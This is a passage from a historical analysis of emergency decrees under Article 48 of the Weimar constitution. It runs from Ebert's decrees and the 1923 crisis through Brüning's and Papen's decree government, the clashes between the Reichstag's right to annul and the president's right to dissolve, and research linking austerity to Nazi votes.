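The decree issued after right-wing terrorists murdered the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, on 24 June 1922 was much closer to a statute. Chancellor Joseph Wirth read it to the Reichstag the same day. The *Decree on the Protection of the Republic (June 24, 1922)*, in German History in Documents and Images, allowed the authorities to ban meetings and associations that encouraged violence against republican ministers, and to close a newspaper for up to four months. It created new offences, including insulting the flag, with prison terms of three months to five years, and set up a new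 court attached to the Reichsgericht to try them. Ebert would appoint four of the court's seven members, who did not need to be qualified as judges, and the court could try acts committed before the decree.

Ebert's decree was criminal law, though issued by the president. The danger was real, since the same organisation had murdered Erzberger the previous August. About four weeks later, in July, the Reichstag replaced the decree with an almost identical act. This is probably the best example of an emergency decree making law without displacing the legislature.

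On 12 October 1922 Ebert went further and issued a decree against speculation in foreign currency, although there was no uprising to put down. The government could argue that a collapsing currency would eventually cause unrest, but it could have said the same of almost any serious economic problem. In 1923 Ebert used Article 48 to issue rules on the coal industry and on adjusting taxes for inflation.

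Jacobi's paper shows that the government usually moved rules issued under Article 48 to parliamentary authority later. On 8 May 1923 Ebert repealed the currency decree and the government reissued the rules under an emergency statute; the two texts appear one after the other in the law gazette. The coal and tax decrees of 13 October 1923 were moved to the authority of an enabling act within five days. Another tax decree followed on 7 December, the day before the Reichstag passed the second enabling act of that autumn, and the cabinet reissued it under that act on 19 December. Ministers evidently used Article 48 when they could not or would not wait, and preferred parliamentary authority once they had it. The habit was sensible, but no rule required them to continue it.

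The reform of the criminal courts in January 1924 is poor evidence of how far presidents had stretched Article 48, although it is sometimes cited as another step in the clause's spread. This is because the second enabling act was then in force and gave the cabinet a simpler way to legislate.

Schmitt thought the Reichstag was partly to blame. At Jena he warned that deputies could leave the promised statute unwritten so that the government could issue decrees they did not want to pass themselves but did not want lifted either. He called this a system of disguised delegation. Unlike an enabling act, it required neither a vote nor a statement of the limits of the power parliament was giving away.

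### How many decrees Ebert issued

Published totals for the use of Article 48 differ widely, partly because they cover different years. Stibbe gives 50 uses for 1919 and another 70 for 1920–1923, but some of the 1919 uses rested on a provisional law of that February, before Article 48 existed. The historian Richard Evans gives 136 for Ebert's whole presidency. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's figure of 63 covers 1923 and 1924, so it overlaps with Stibbe's figure for 1920–1923 and cannot be added to it.

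These numbers are hard to reconcile. The difference between Stibbe's 120 and Evans's 136 leaves 16 uses for the period after 1923. If the museum counted in the same way, at least 47 of its 63 belong to 1923, and no more than 23 remain for the three years before. That seems low, because those years included the Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch, the Ruhr rising and the communist rising of March 1921. More likely, Stibbe, Evans and the museum counted different things as a "use".

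Ebert often ended one decree by issuing another, and Kurz's total of 104 leaves out decrees that only repealed earlier ones, which could account for much of the gap between Kurz and Evans. Some decrees also rested only partly on Article 48, such as the coal decree of 18 October 1923, which relied on it for the repeal and on the enabling act for the new rules. A total is a poor measure of the decrees' importance, because a short local ban counts as much as placing the whole country under military rule.

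### The military emergency of 1923

On 26 September 1923, Ebert gave executive power throughout Germany to Geßler, the defence minister. This was the only departure from the April 1920 agreement that such power should stay with the civil authorities.

The army's intervention in Saxony went well beyond keeping order. A decree of 29 October authorised the chancellor to remove ministers and officials there. His commissioner, Rudolf Heinze, dismissed the government, and the local commander, General Müller, ordered the Saxon parliament not to meet. In Thuringia the army supervised the schools and gave pupils the day off for a religious holiday. Preuss argued in the press that the national government had no right to demand that the Saxon ministers resign, so their refusal could not be a breach of duty that justified force under the first paragraph of Article 48. When the *Berliner Volkszeitung*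 called the action a coup, Geßler banned the paper.

Carl Severing, the Prussian interior minister, later said that the decision to send in the army had cost him sleepless nights. He had supported it because he feared that the communists might otherwise take over Saxony and Thuringia. He preferred the army to a Prussian-led police operation because the army did not belong to any one Land. His argument is serious, but it does not explain why the government treated Bavaria differently. Hans von Seeckt, the head of the army, told Severing on the night of 8–9 November that troops would not fire on other troops if part of the army joined a right-wing coup. He had said the same during the putsch of 1920. The government could therefore rely on the army against the left, but much less against the right.

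That same night, as Hitler attempted a putsch in Munich, Ebert transferred executive power from Geßler to Seeckt and gave Seeckt command of all the armed forces. This was a considerable risk, because some of the people around Seeckt had hoped for years to use Article 48 to set up an army dictatorship legally. Stibbe nevertheless credits Seeckt with helping to preserve Ebert's authority in the weeks that followed.

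The emergency ended on 28 February 1924, at Seeckt's request rather than the cabinet's. By then the putsch had failed and the unrest had subsided. The army also had reason to give up the role, since governing made it responsible for unpopular decisions, which the agreement of 1920 had been meant to avoid. Ebert could have withdrawn the power earlier, and the Reichstag could have demanded that he do so. But the return to civilian rule depended heavily on Seeckt's willingness to leave, because if he had refused, they would have needed other soldiers to enforce the order.

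### The enabling acts of October and December

During the same months, the cabinet governed the economy under powers that the Reichstag had temporarily given it through enabling acts. The National Assembly and the Reichstag passed eight such acts between 1919 and 1923. The last two, of 13 October and 8 December 1923, were the most far-reaching.

| | Military emergency | First enabling act | Second enabling act |
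|---|---|---|---|
| Who granted the power | President, with a minister's signature | Reichstag, by two-thirds | Reichstag, by two-thirds |
| Who held it | Geßler, then Seeckt | Gustav Stresemann's cabinet | Wilhelm Marx's cabinet |
| Relation to the constitution | Seven rights open to suspension; anything more in dispute | Could depart from basic rights | No departure allowed |
| Time limit | None | A change of government or of its parties; at latest 31 March 1924 | 15 February 1924 |
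| Parliament's control | Could demand that measures be lifted | Could repeal the act | Could repeal the act; committee heard before each decree |
| End | 28 February 1924, at Seeckt's request | 2–3 November 1923, when the Social Democrats left the cabinet | 15 February 1924, on expiry |

Stresemann's cabinet issued 45 decrees in three weeks. These decrees set up the Rentenbank, which could issue its own banknotes, and cut the number of public employees. The first act did not allow the cabinet to change working hours or the funding of social insurance. Marx's cabinet issued 68 decrees under the second act, which dropped those exceptions. Before each decree, the cabinet had to consult two committees in confidence, one from the Reichstag and one from the Reichsrat.

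Stibbe argues that these acts strengthened parliament. He says the centre parties feared that extremists would obstruct urgent business, for example by forcing the Reichstag to set up committees of inquiry, which a fifth of its members could do. Giving the government temporary powers let it act while parliament decided the terms, in his view. The acts' opponents lend this argument some support. Count Kuno von Westarp, the nationalist leader, opposed the first act, saying it would be better to have further chaos followed by a dictatorship independent of parliament. Severing wanted the cabinet, which depended on parliament, to have its own powers as a counterweight to the president and the generals.

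The case is weaker for the second act. The Social Democrats were then in opposition and could have blocked it. Eduard Bernstein, a veteran Social Democratic deputy, defended the vote in favour because the alternative was a dissolution and up to sixty days of rule under Article 48, with no Reichstag to influence economic policy. So the party consented partly because the president could otherwise legislate without it. The act was still better than that, since it lent power on stated terms, including a committee and a fixed end date, but the deputies were not free to simply keep their power.

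Article 48 and the enabling act also came into conflict. On 8 October the left-wing government of Saxony used the fourth paragraph of Article 48 to make employers keep their workers. A week later Stresemann's cabinet overrode that decree under the enabling act. The Saxon labour minister insisted that his rules still applied, and the dispute ended only when Heinze took over and announced that they did not. The army's action in Saxony then drove the Social Democrats out of the cabinet, which ended the first enabling act at once because the act depended on the government's party composition. The cabinet had no enabling act for the next five weeks, and it fell back on Article 48 to issue the tax decree of 7 December.

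The enabling acts returned power to parliament more reliably than the military emergency did. Each act specified when it would end, and extending it would have required a new two-thirds vote, whereas military rule lasted until somebody ended it. This protection depended on who controlled the vote, as Hitler's use of the same device in March 1933 would show. Decrees made under an act also did not expire with it. Marx's cabinet used the second act to override the eight-hour day, supposedly temporarily, but the decree remained in force after the act expired.

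## Parliament's right to annul against the president's right to dissolve

An emergency decree had no end date, so only a majority of the Reichstag could force an unwilling president to lift it. The wartime Reichstag had hardly used its similar right, but in July 1930 a majority voted to annul decrees that the government was determined to keep. Eight days later, most of the rejected measures were law again.

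### July 1930, day by day

Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party had become chancellor after Müller's cabinet broke up in March over unemployment insurance. He had no majority, but Hindenburg had promised to let him use Article 48 if parliament refused his programme. Deputies were already discussing a dissolution in April. That summer the small Economic Party, which supported Brüning, moved that the Reichstag be dissolved at once if the government's finance and insurance bills found no majority. The house rejected the motion, according to the entry *Reichstag* in the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's index to the parliamentary records.

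The finance bill of 3 July was meant to close a deficit that rising unemployment kept widening. The Reichstag accepted its first article, as the government acknowledged in its *Erklärung der Reichsregierung über die Maßnahmen zur Deckung des Reichshaushalts*, but rejected the bill on 16 July by 256 votes to 193 (Weimarer Republik, *July 1930*). Brüning withdrew it, and Hindenburg issued the measures the same day in two emergency decrees, one to cover the deficit and one to let municipalities tax drinks. Hensel (1930), in *Verfassungswidrigkeit der Notverordnung*, notes that these decrees left the budget to ordinary legislation.

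The Social Democrats moved to annul both decrees. On 17 July Alfred Hugenberg, leader of the German Nationalists, offered Brüning his party's help in postponing the vote until the last days of September. *Auf des Messers Schneide!* (1930), the front-page story in the Social Democrats' daily, Vorwärts, prints the terms. In return for its help, Hugenberg's party wanted a truly right-wing national cabinet and guarantees of a new government in Prussia, where the Social Democrats were in power. Brüning had his state secretary reply that an immediate decision was better. The paper's editors thought that Hugenberg was counting on Brüning's fear of defeat, and that Brüning was counting on the Nationalists' fear of an election.

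That evening the justice minister, Johann Victor Bredt, gave a radio talk on Article 48 without mentioning the decrees. He told listeners that nobody could use the clause to shut out the Reichstag, because parliament still had the last word.

The Reichstag voted 236 to 221 to annul the decrees on the morning of 18 July. The Social Democrats, Communists, Nazis and Hugenberg's wing of the Nationalists voted for annulment. More than two dozen Nationalists had broken with Hugenberg the night before to follow Westarp, who wanted to save the government. If eight more deputies had changed sides, the decrees would have survived.

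Brüning then took the president's order dissolving the Reichstag from a red dispatch case and read it out, according to Time's *Hindenburg into Dictator*. Sun (Auckland)'s *Reichstag Dissolved* (1930) reports that Communists shouted "Down with Hindenburg". Since Brüning had the order with him, Hindenburg must have signed it before anyone knew the result. Hindenburg also lifted both decrees that day, as the third paragraph of Article 48 required.

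On 26 July he issued a new decree. Its tax sections were essentially the measures that the Reichstag had annulled, and Hensel thought the changes had no constitutional significance. The decree went further than the earlier ones by putting the whole budget into force until parliament passed a budget law. It also cut unemployment benefits, according to the Dutch chronicle *Regering negeert Rijksdag*.

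After the dissolution, no parliament could annul the new decree until the new Reichstag met on 13 October, 87 days later. The constitution would have allowed 90 days. Hindenburg set the election for 14 September, 58 days after the dissolution and the last Sunday within the sixty-day limit, and Article 23 then gave the new Reichstag up to thirty days to meet. Weltzien, a finance ministry official writing in the same journal issue as Hensel, explains when the taxes fell due. Public employees paid a levy of 2.5 per cent of their salaries from 1 September. People with incomes above 8,000 marks paid a surcharge on their income tax, and for most of them the first instalment was due on 10 October, three days before the Reichstag met.

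On 6 August the Reichstag's standing committee decided that it had no power to annul the decree or to declare it unconstitutional.

### Whether the president could reissue what parliament had annulled

Albert Hensel, a law professor at Königsberg, published his article in the *Deutsche Juristen-Zeitung*, a lawyers' journal, on 1 September, two weeks before the election. He thought most newspaper critics had missed the main problem.

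Freymuth, the judge who had complained in 1924 about the missing statute, argued in the *Berliner Tageblatt* that economic trouble could never justify emergency measures. Hensel replied that the order protected by Article 48 included the state's finances, so a financial collapse would damage it even if the people it ruined bore it patiently. He was wary of citing Ebert's decrees as precedents, because the government of 1923 had also needed enabling acts. He also refused to rely on the doctrine of presidential discretion, because it limited what courts could review and he was asking what the constitution allowed the president to do.

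He accepted that public order had probably not yet broken down in July 1930, but Article 48 also covered danger to public order. The deficit was growing, and every month of delay made it harder to cover with new taxes. The government could therefore reasonably expect an acute crisis before a new Reichstag could act.

Adopting the budget by decree was harder to justify. Richard Grau argued in the *Vossische Zeitung* that only a formal law could adopt one, as Schmitt had also said at Jena. Hensel thought this objection lost much of its force because the decree left the final budget to parliament. If the president may authorise spending and raise the revenue for it, he can already do most of what a budget does.

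Hensel's main concern was the link between the decree and the dissolution. The government relied on an emergency, but part of that emergency was the absence of a parliament, which the government itself had caused. Nor could it claim that the Reichstag would have agreed, since the Reichstag had just refused. Hensel would have had little objection if the president had decreed the same measures while the Reichstag was sitting and the deputies had let them stand. A memorandum by State Secretary Joël, which Hensel knew of only from the press, apparently took a stricter view even of that case. Hensel doubted that the framers had meant Article 48 as a remedy for an inactive parliament, because he thought they would then have written its third paragraph differently.

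The government's defenders could argue that a dissolved Reichstag no longer had a will that the government could defy, and that the next Reichstag could annul the decree. Hensel considered both answers formalistic. The decree was valid law until someone lifted it, so annulment alone would not undo what officials had already done under it. The new Reichstag would need a complicated set of statutes to undo those actions, and in practice much of the decree's effect would be permanent.

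Hensel still upheld the decree by treating the president and the Reichstag as equals, each with a mandate from the voters. The Reichstag could try to remove an obstructive president through a popular vote under Article 43. By analogy, he argued, the president could use a dissolution to get past an inactive Reichstag for a limited time. He admitted that this reading could set a dangerous precedent. He found it tolerable only if the president and the government were loyal to the constitution in substance, and he saw no reason to doubt that Hindenburg and Brüning were.

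The analogy with Article 43 is weak. Removing a president took a two-thirds majority in the Reichstag and a referendum, whereas dissolving the Reichstag took only two signatures, and a dissolved Reichstag could not begin proceedings against anyone. The condition of loyalty is a bigger problem, because parliament most needed the right to annul when it could not trust the president. On Hensel's reading, a disloyal president's decree would be unconstitutional, but no parliament would be sitting to lift it, and most lawyers thought the courts had to accept the president's judgement of the emergency.

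### The September election and the policy of toleration

The Social Democrats knew that annulment would lead to a dissolution. Their newspaper, Vorwärts, said so on the morning of the vote and added that the party wanted the people to judge Brüning's policy. The voters punished both sides. The introduction to *Der Volksentscheid des 14. September* (1930), an article on the result in the Nazi newspaper Völkischer Beobachter, records that the Nazis won 107 seats and became the second-largest party, while most parties of the centre lost heavily. The Nazis had previously held 12 seats. The Social Democrats fell from 153 to 143, and the Communists rose from 54 to 77.

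Brüning still had Hindenburg's support and stayed in office. The Social Democrats then decided to tolerate his government. They stayed outside it, voted against motions of no confidence and helped defeat motions to annul the decrees.

The Social Democrats had several reasons not to bring Brüning down. Hindenburg might replace him with a government further to the right that depended on Hugenberg or Hitler, and another election would probably give the Nazis still more seats. The Social Democrats also governed Prussia, and with it the largest police force in Germany, in a coalition with Brüning's Centre Party. They had reason to fear that the Centre would leave that coalition if they overthrew a Centre chancellor. Hugenberg's terms in July had shown that the right wanted Prussia too.

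The decision was a sharp reversal. In July, Vorwärts had argued that any deputy who declined to annul the decrees approved of their content and shared responsibility for them. By that standard, the Social Democrats became responsible for wage cuts and taxes they had fought an election to stop.

When the new Reichstag met, the Communists, the Nazis and the Nationalists each moved to annul the decree of 26 July. The deputies sent the motions to committee and eventually rejected them. The Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand und Notverordnungen*, the index entry for 1930–1932, also records the better-known defeat by 292 votes to 254. That vote, in the tenth sitting on 6 December, concerned a different decree, issued on 1 December 1930 and covering the economy and public finances.

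The Social Democrats decided that vote. If all 143 of them were present and voted with the government, only about 149 other deputies did so. Had the Social Democrats merely abstained, the motion to annul the decree would have passed by 254 to about 149.

The index gives these figures for the main recorded votes on annulment:

| Date of vote | Decree | For annulment | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1930 | 1 December 1930, economy and finances | 254 | 292 |
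| October 1931 | All decrees since 10 February 1931 | 233 | 335 |
| October 1931 | 5 June 1931, economy and finances | 233 | 334 |
| October 1931 | 24 August 1931, budgets of the Länder and municipalities | 237 | 321 |
| October 1931 | 6 October 1931, economy, finances and political violence | 246 | 302, with 20 abstentions |

In February 1932 the deputies avoided a direct decision on the decree of 8 December 1931 by voting 289 to 252 to send the motions to committee.

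The decree of June 1931 had been in force for more than four months before the Reichstag voted on it, because most deputies had agreed to stay away from Berlin over the summer. Parliament could annul a decree only while in session, and the parties that tolerated Brüning did not want it to meet often.

Toleration did leave some room for bargaining. In October 1931 the Social Democrats' parliamentary leader, Rudolf Breitscheid, and colleagues introduced a bill to amend the latest decree, covering unemployment, pensions, criminal procedure and other matters. The Bavarian People's Party proposed its own amendments. Such proposals allowed a party to press for changes without forcing the president to choose between giving in and dissolving parliament.

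### The choice facing a majority

The Social Democrats' reversal makes more sense as a choice between branches. A majority that disliked a decree faced the following possibilities:

- **Tolerate it.** The decree stays in force. Parliament keeps sitting, and deputies can seek amendments or annul the decree later.
- **Annul it.**
  - The president accepts the vote, and the decree ends.
  - The president dissolves the Reichstag. He can then reissue the decree, and for up to 60 days before the election, and perhaps 30 days after it, no parliament can annul it.
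    - The annulling parties do well at the election. They can annul the decree again, though people have paid some of the taxes by then.
    - They do badly. The decree probably stays, and they have less influence in the new Reichstag than before.

A little algebra shows which of these considerations matter. Let *c* be the harm that the majority expects from the decree, and *q* the probability that the president dissolves parliament if the majority annuls it. Let *p* be the probability that the majority does well at the election. If it does, it gains *g* by ending the decree late, and if it does badly, it suffers a further loss *L*. Tolerating the decree is then worth −*c*. Annulling it costs nothing if the president gives way, so it is worth *q*(−*c* + *pg* − (1 − *p*)*L*). Annulment is the better choice only if

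(1 − *q*)*c* + *q*(*pg* − (1 − *p*)*L*) > 0.

If the majority is certain that the president will dissolve parliament, *q* is 1 and the first term disappears. The harm done by the decree then affects the decision only through *g*, which cannot be larger than *c* and shrinks as the decree takes effect. The rest of the calculation depends on the election. A majority that sees a one-in-four chance of doing well should annul only if the benefit of ending the decree late is more than three times the loss from a bad election.

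The threat of dissolution can deter the majority even when the president might not carry it out. Suppose, for illustration, that the decree does one unit of harm, that ending it late recovers half a unit, that a bad election does two units of harm and that *p* is again one in four. Annulment is then worthwhile only if *q* is below about 42 per cent, so the majority would tolerate the decree even if it thought the president slightly more likely than not to back down.

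This fits what the Social Democrats did. In July 1930 they expected a dissolution but annulled the decrees anyway, because they were willing to face the voters. By December the president's powers had not changed, but the Nazis had gained 95 seats and the Social Democrats had good reason to expect another election to go worse. They also had evidence that Hindenburg would carry out his threat to dissolve parliament.

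The Communists and the Nazis, who wanted to destroy parliament, expected to gain from new elections, so the threat of dissolution hardly deterred them and they kept moving to annul the president's decrees. The threat mainly discouraged the parties that wanted parliamentary government to survive from using annulment, parliament's strongest right against the decrees.

Dissolution also carried risks for the government. Brüning's supporters lost seats in September 1930, and during the campaign he had told a party meeting that something close to catastrophe would follow if the government lost. But neither he nor Hindenburg lost office through the result, and Hindenburg's office, unlike the deputies' seats, was not at stake in the election.

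The majority that rejected the taxes in July 1930 agreed on little else, and the Social Democrats could not have formed a government with Hugenberg, the Communists and the Nazis. A state with a growing deficit also needs a budget. This is a good argument against letting a purely negative majority block everything, but it doesn't show that the president had no alternative. Vorwärts complained that Brüning had attended talks with the Social Democrats merely "as a guest", while he negotiated with Hugenberg in earnest. The paper was hardly neutral, but Hindenburg had wanted a cabinet without the Social Democrats from the beginning, so the lack of a majority was partly the result of his own choice.

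The index also doesn't show how many deputies voted out of fear of an election. Some wanted to protect the Prussian coalition, and others thought the decrees necessary. Still, deputies would have risked much less by annulling a decree if the president couldn't have dissolved the Reichstag in response, which is why some later constitutions forbid dissolving parliament during an emergency. A narrower rule, requiring the new Reichstag's consent before the president could reissue an annulled decree, would also have helped. The taxes of July 1930 would then have had to wait until October.

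### 12 September 1932

Toleration ended after Hindenburg dropped Brüning in May 1932 and appointed Papen, who had very little support in parliament. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag in June. Papen's takeover of the Prussian government the next month removed one of the Social Democrats' main reasons for restraint. The Nazis became the largest party in the election of 31 July, with 37.4 per cent of the vote.

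The new Reichstag met on 12 September to debate the government's programme. Ernst Torgler, a Communist leader, moved to change the agenda so that the Reichstag would vote at once on annulling an economic decree of 4 September and on no confidence in Papen. A single deputy could have blocked the change by objecting, but nobody did. Papen had expected a longer debate and had come without the dissolution order, which Hindenburg had already signed. He sent for it during a half-hour break.

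When the deputies returned, Hermann Göring, the Nazi who presided over the Reichstag, opened the vote immediately. Papen stood and asked to speak, but Göring told him voting had begun. Papen put the dissolution order on Göring's table and walked out with his ministers. The deputies went on voting and passed Torgler's motions together by 512 to 42, with five abstentions. Some accounts give 513 to 32, but 42 fits better because the two main parties that still backed Papen held 44 seats between them.

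Göring read out the dissolution order only after announcing the result. He then declared it invalid because the Reichstag had just voted out Papen, the chancellor who had countersigned it. Papen replied that the order had been on the table before the vote ended, and that the Reichstag had therefore already been dissolved and could not vote him out.

Papen had the better legal case. He was chancellor when he countersigned the dissolution order, and Article 54 required a chancellor who lost the Reichstag's confidence to resign, so the vote did not remove him by itself. Article 33 also gave members of the government the right to speak outside the agenda. Göring could answer that this right applied to debates and that a vote had already started. But if a dissolution order took effect once it reached the table, a chancellor could stop any vote he was about to lose by delivering one.

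Papen's view prevailed in practice, and Germans voted again on 6 November, 55 days later. The government treated the vote of 12 September as void, so the decree of 4 September stayed in force although more than nine-tenths of the deputies voting had rejected it. In 1930 Hindenburg had at least lifted the annulled decrees before reissuing their contents.

The two dissolution orders also gave different reasons. The July 1930 order cited the Reichstag's demand that the president lift his decrees, while the September 1932 order cited the danger that it would demand the lifting of a particular decree. Article 25 allowed a dissolution "only once for the same reason", but a president who wanted another reason could issue another decree.

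## Decrees as the ordinary way of governing, 1930–1932

In 1930 the Reichstag still made most of Germany's law. In 1932 it passed five laws, while Hindenburg issued sixty emergency decrees.

| Year | Days the Reichstag sat | Laws it passed | Emergency decrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 94 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 41 | 34 | 44 |
| 1932 | 13 | 5 | 60 |

The Reichstag passed fewer laws partly because it met less often, but it also passed fewer on the days it met. It passed about one law per sitting day in 1930 and fewer than one every two sitting days in 1932.

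Schneider (1953), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, gives the same numbers of laws but counts 42 decrees for 1931. The difference may come from how minor decrees were counted. On 28 March 1931, for instance, Hindenburg issued one decree against political violence and another that only repealed an earlier decree on the misuse of weapons, according to the index to the Reichstagsprotokolle, the printed records of parliament.

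A bigger problem, as with the totals for Ebert, is that the decrees differed greatly in size. Reclam's *Verordnung des Reichspräsidenten zur Sicherung von Wirtschaft und Finanzen* (1931), a pocket edition of the decree of 1 December 1930 with short notes, runs to 256 pages. Schneider adds that decrees increasingly authorised the cabinet to supplement or even change their rules. The table leaves out the orders that ministers issued in this way. The decree of 24 August 1931 also let Land governments balance their budgets by decree and depart from Land law. According to a file list in Archivportal-D, the Bavarian minister-president, Heinrich Held, wrote to Brüning in February 1932 about where the Reich's powers under Article 48 ended and those of the Länder began.

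The combined number of laws and decrees fell from 103 in 1930 to 65 in 1932, but the size of the decrees makes it unlikely that the state was legislating less.

### What the large decrees contained

Five decrees carried most of Brüning's financial programme. Ettmeier, Kriwoluzky and colleagues (2025), in *Fatal Austerity*, summarise their contents:

| Date | Main economic measures |
|---|---|
| 26 July 1930 | Levy on public employees; higher income tax for single people; beer and local poll taxes; higher unemployment insurance contributions and stricter conditions for benefit |
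| 1 December 1930 | Lower pay for civil servants; higher taxes on income, beer and tobacco |
| 5 June 1931 | A "crisis tax"; lower public pay; lower unemployment benefits and a longer wait for them |
| 6 October 1931 | Further cuts to public pay and pensions; no new public buildings for two and a half years |
| 8 December 1931 | Cuts to pay, wages, prices, rents and interest; higher sales tax; a tax on capital flight |

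Other decrees dealt with political conflict. The decree of March 1931 restricted meetings, posters and newspapers. In April 1932 Hindenburg banned the SA and SS, the Nazi paramilitary forces, but he lifted the ban in June, after Papen had replaced Brüning. Papen also used decrees to partly reverse austerity, with tax credits and subsidies for firms that hired workers. The Reichstag never voted to approve either the austerity policy or its partial reversal.

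The last of Brüning's five large decrees shows how much a single one could cover. Hindenburg signed it on the evening of 8 December 1931, after hearing a final report from Brüning, as the newspaper article *Notverordnung unterzeichnet* describes. It had nine parts and filled 46 pages of the law gazette. Another newspaper, in *Die neue Notverordnung*, told its readers that it could not print even a long extract. A Merseburg paper headlined its summary *Die Katastrophen-Notverordnung* (1931), "the catastrophe decree". The main provisions were these:

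- **Prices and interest.** The decree lowered interest rates and the prices that cartels and guilds had fixed. Carl Goerdeler, the mayor of Leipzig, became commissioner for price cuts.
- **Housing.** Rents fell by ten per cent, and the government began to dismantle rent and housing controls.
- **Debt.** Property owners gained protection against forced sale. The Karlsruher Zeitung's *Vollstreckungsschutz* reprints special rules for farms, forests and market gardens.
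- **Wages and pay.** Wages went back to their level of 1927, a cut of 10 to 15 per cent. Civil servants lost 9 per cent, but the decree calculated this on their pay before the earlier cuts, so they lost slightly more than 10 per cent of what they were actually earning.
- **Benefits and taxes.** Social benefits fell. The sales tax rose from 0.85 to 2 per cent, and people who moved their capital abroad had to pay a 25 per cent tax.
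- **Public order.** The decree banned political uniforms.

The decree rewrote millions of private contracts, including leases, loans and wage agreements. The reasoning was that people could live on lower wages if prices and rents fell too. Combining these measures also made the decree awkward to oppose. The German Nationalists immediately moved to annul the whole decree, but a deputy who voted for their motion to stop the wage cut would also have voted to end the rent cut, the farmers' protection and the ban on Nazi uniforms.

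Pay cuts for officials also raised a constitutional problem. Article 129 declared civil servants' acquired rights inviolable, and it was not among the seven articles the president could suspend. Blomeyer puts it first among the basic rights that lawyers argued over in connection with these decrees. The cuts mostly spared soldiers. Officers from lieutenant colonel upwards lost the full 9 per cent and most majors lost 5 per cent, but captains and everyone below them lost nothing.

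Germany was clearly in crisis in December 1931. About five million people were out of work, and the banking system had nearly collapsed that summer. But Brüning's decrees may not have been mainly a response to that danger. As Ettmeier and colleagues explain, some historians think he accepted a deeper slump to prove to the Allies that Germany could not pay reparations. Others think he wanted to convince foreign creditors that Germany would honour its debts. In his memoirs, published in 1970, Brüning wrote that Germany could make a weapon of its disease, though historians treat the memoirs with caution. Under both interpretations, the decrees had a long-term foreign policy aim, whereas Article 48 allowed only measures to restore security and order.

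Brüning's defenders reply that he had no choice. The economic historian Knut Borchardt argued in 1979 that the state's debts ruled out any alternative to austerity. Carl-Ludwig Holtfrerich disputed this in 1982, and the argument has continued since. If Borchardt is right, a parliamentary government would have had to make similar cuts, but it would still have needed a majority to agree on who bore them.

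### Austerity and the Nazi vote

Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2021), in *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party*, tested whether these policies helped Hitler. They compared spending figures for 98 cities of more than 50,000 inhabitants, and tax figures for 1,024 districts, with the results of the four Reichstag elections from September 1930 to March 1933.

Their basic model for the cities is

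N(c,t) = α + β₁ ln G(c,t) + β₂ ln U(c,t) + β₃ ln Y(c,t) + μ(c) + δ(t) + e(c,t).

Here N is the Nazi share of the vote in city c at election t, G is the city's spending, U is unemployment, and Y is new housing construction, a proxy for economic output. The term μ(c) removes lasting differences between cities, such as religion, and δ(t) removes whatever affected all cities alike in a given year. The last term is the error. The coefficient β₁ therefore shows whether the Nazis gained more in cities where spending fell more.

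In one model in *Fiscal austerity and the rise of the Nazis* (Galofré Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2020), spending that was one standard deviation higher went with a Nazi vote share 0.42 standard deviations lower (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.68). Across the paper's different measures of austerity, the effect was mostly between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation, or two to five percentage points of the vote.

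Local economic collapse might have caused both the cities' spending cuts and the Nazi votes, so the study checks the effect of austerity in two ways. The first uses the share of each city's 1929 budget that came from national transfers. Cities that depended heavily on transfers suffered more from the national cuts, whatever their local conditions, and the estimate based on this difference was slightly larger than the ordinary one. The second compares neighbouring districts on opposite sides of a Land or provincial border, where economic conditions were similar but budgets differed. The Nazis again did better where austerity was harsher.

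The tax results are weaker. Higher wage taxes were associated with more Nazi votes when the study compared September 1930 with March 1933, but the effect almost disappeared for the elections of 1930 and 1932. The result therefore depends on March 1933, when the Nazis were already in power and used violence and intimidation. The study also finds that austerity mainly moved votes away from the Centre, Brüning's own party. This is hard to reconcile with the national results. The Centre stayed close to 12 per cent while the Nazis rose from 18.3 per cent in September 1930 to 37.3 per cent in July 1932, so most of the new Nazi voters must have come from elsewhere.

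The design also can't show how much of that national rise austerity caused, because it compares places with one another and δ(t) removes any effect the decrees had on the whole country at once. Austerity can't explain much of the Nazi breakthrough in September 1930 either, because it came only seven weeks after the first of the five decrees.

King, Rosen and colleagues (2008) offer a rival explanation in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*. They argue that Germans punished the government for the slump much as voters do elsewhere, but that the groups the slump hurt most had different interests, so some turned to the Nazis and others turned away. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues agree that the unemployed were more likely to vote Communist, and find that austerity had larger effects in districts with many self-employed people and civil servants. This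 fits the historian Hans Mommsen's (1973) view that the cuts deeply estranged officials from Brüning, whose decrees they had to carry out, and that the Nazis exploited their disappointment.

The cuts may also have won the Nazis votes indirectly, by deepening the slump. Ettmeier and colleagues used monthly data from 1927 to 1935 to estimate how the economy departed from its usual course after each of the five decrees. They conclude that the decrees reduced output per head by more than four per cent and raised unemployment by almost two million. Five events in eighteen months of financial turmoil are limited evidence, and earlier work by Albrecht Ritschl found that changes in government spending had only small effects on output. But even a much smaller effect would have mattered in a country with five million unemployed.

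None of this isolates the effect of governing by decree. The regressions would probably look much the same if the Reichstag had passed the same cuts as laws. Article 48 matters here because the president used it to put the first of these programmes into force after the Reichstag had rejected it in July 1930.

### Why the practice continued

Timm (1952), in *Die deutsche Sozialpolitik und der Bruch der Großen Koalition im März 1930*, treats the end of Müller's coalition in March 1930 as the decisive break. In this account, the coalition parties had formed the only workable majority in that Reichstag, and afterwards the economic crisis pushed Brüning increasingly to rule by decree. This is a good description of the period after the September election, when Müller's five parties together held only 280 of 577 seats. It is less convincing for the spring, because Brüning told the Reichstag on 1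 April 1930, within two days of taking office, that he was willing to bypass it by decree, before it had rejected any of his bills.

Decrees also had advantages for the parties. The historian Karl Dietrich Bracher, whose view Blomeyer reports, argued that the constitution's division of authority between president and parliament let parties avoid responsibility while the president gained power. Under toleration, a Social Democrat could keep a wage cut in force by voting against its annulment and still tell voters that the party had never voted for the cut. Schmitt had warned of this kind of disguised delegation in 1924. But the parties still took some blame. The Social Democrats lost ten more seats in July 1932, and many of their supporters evidently saw little difference between tolerating a decree and passing it.

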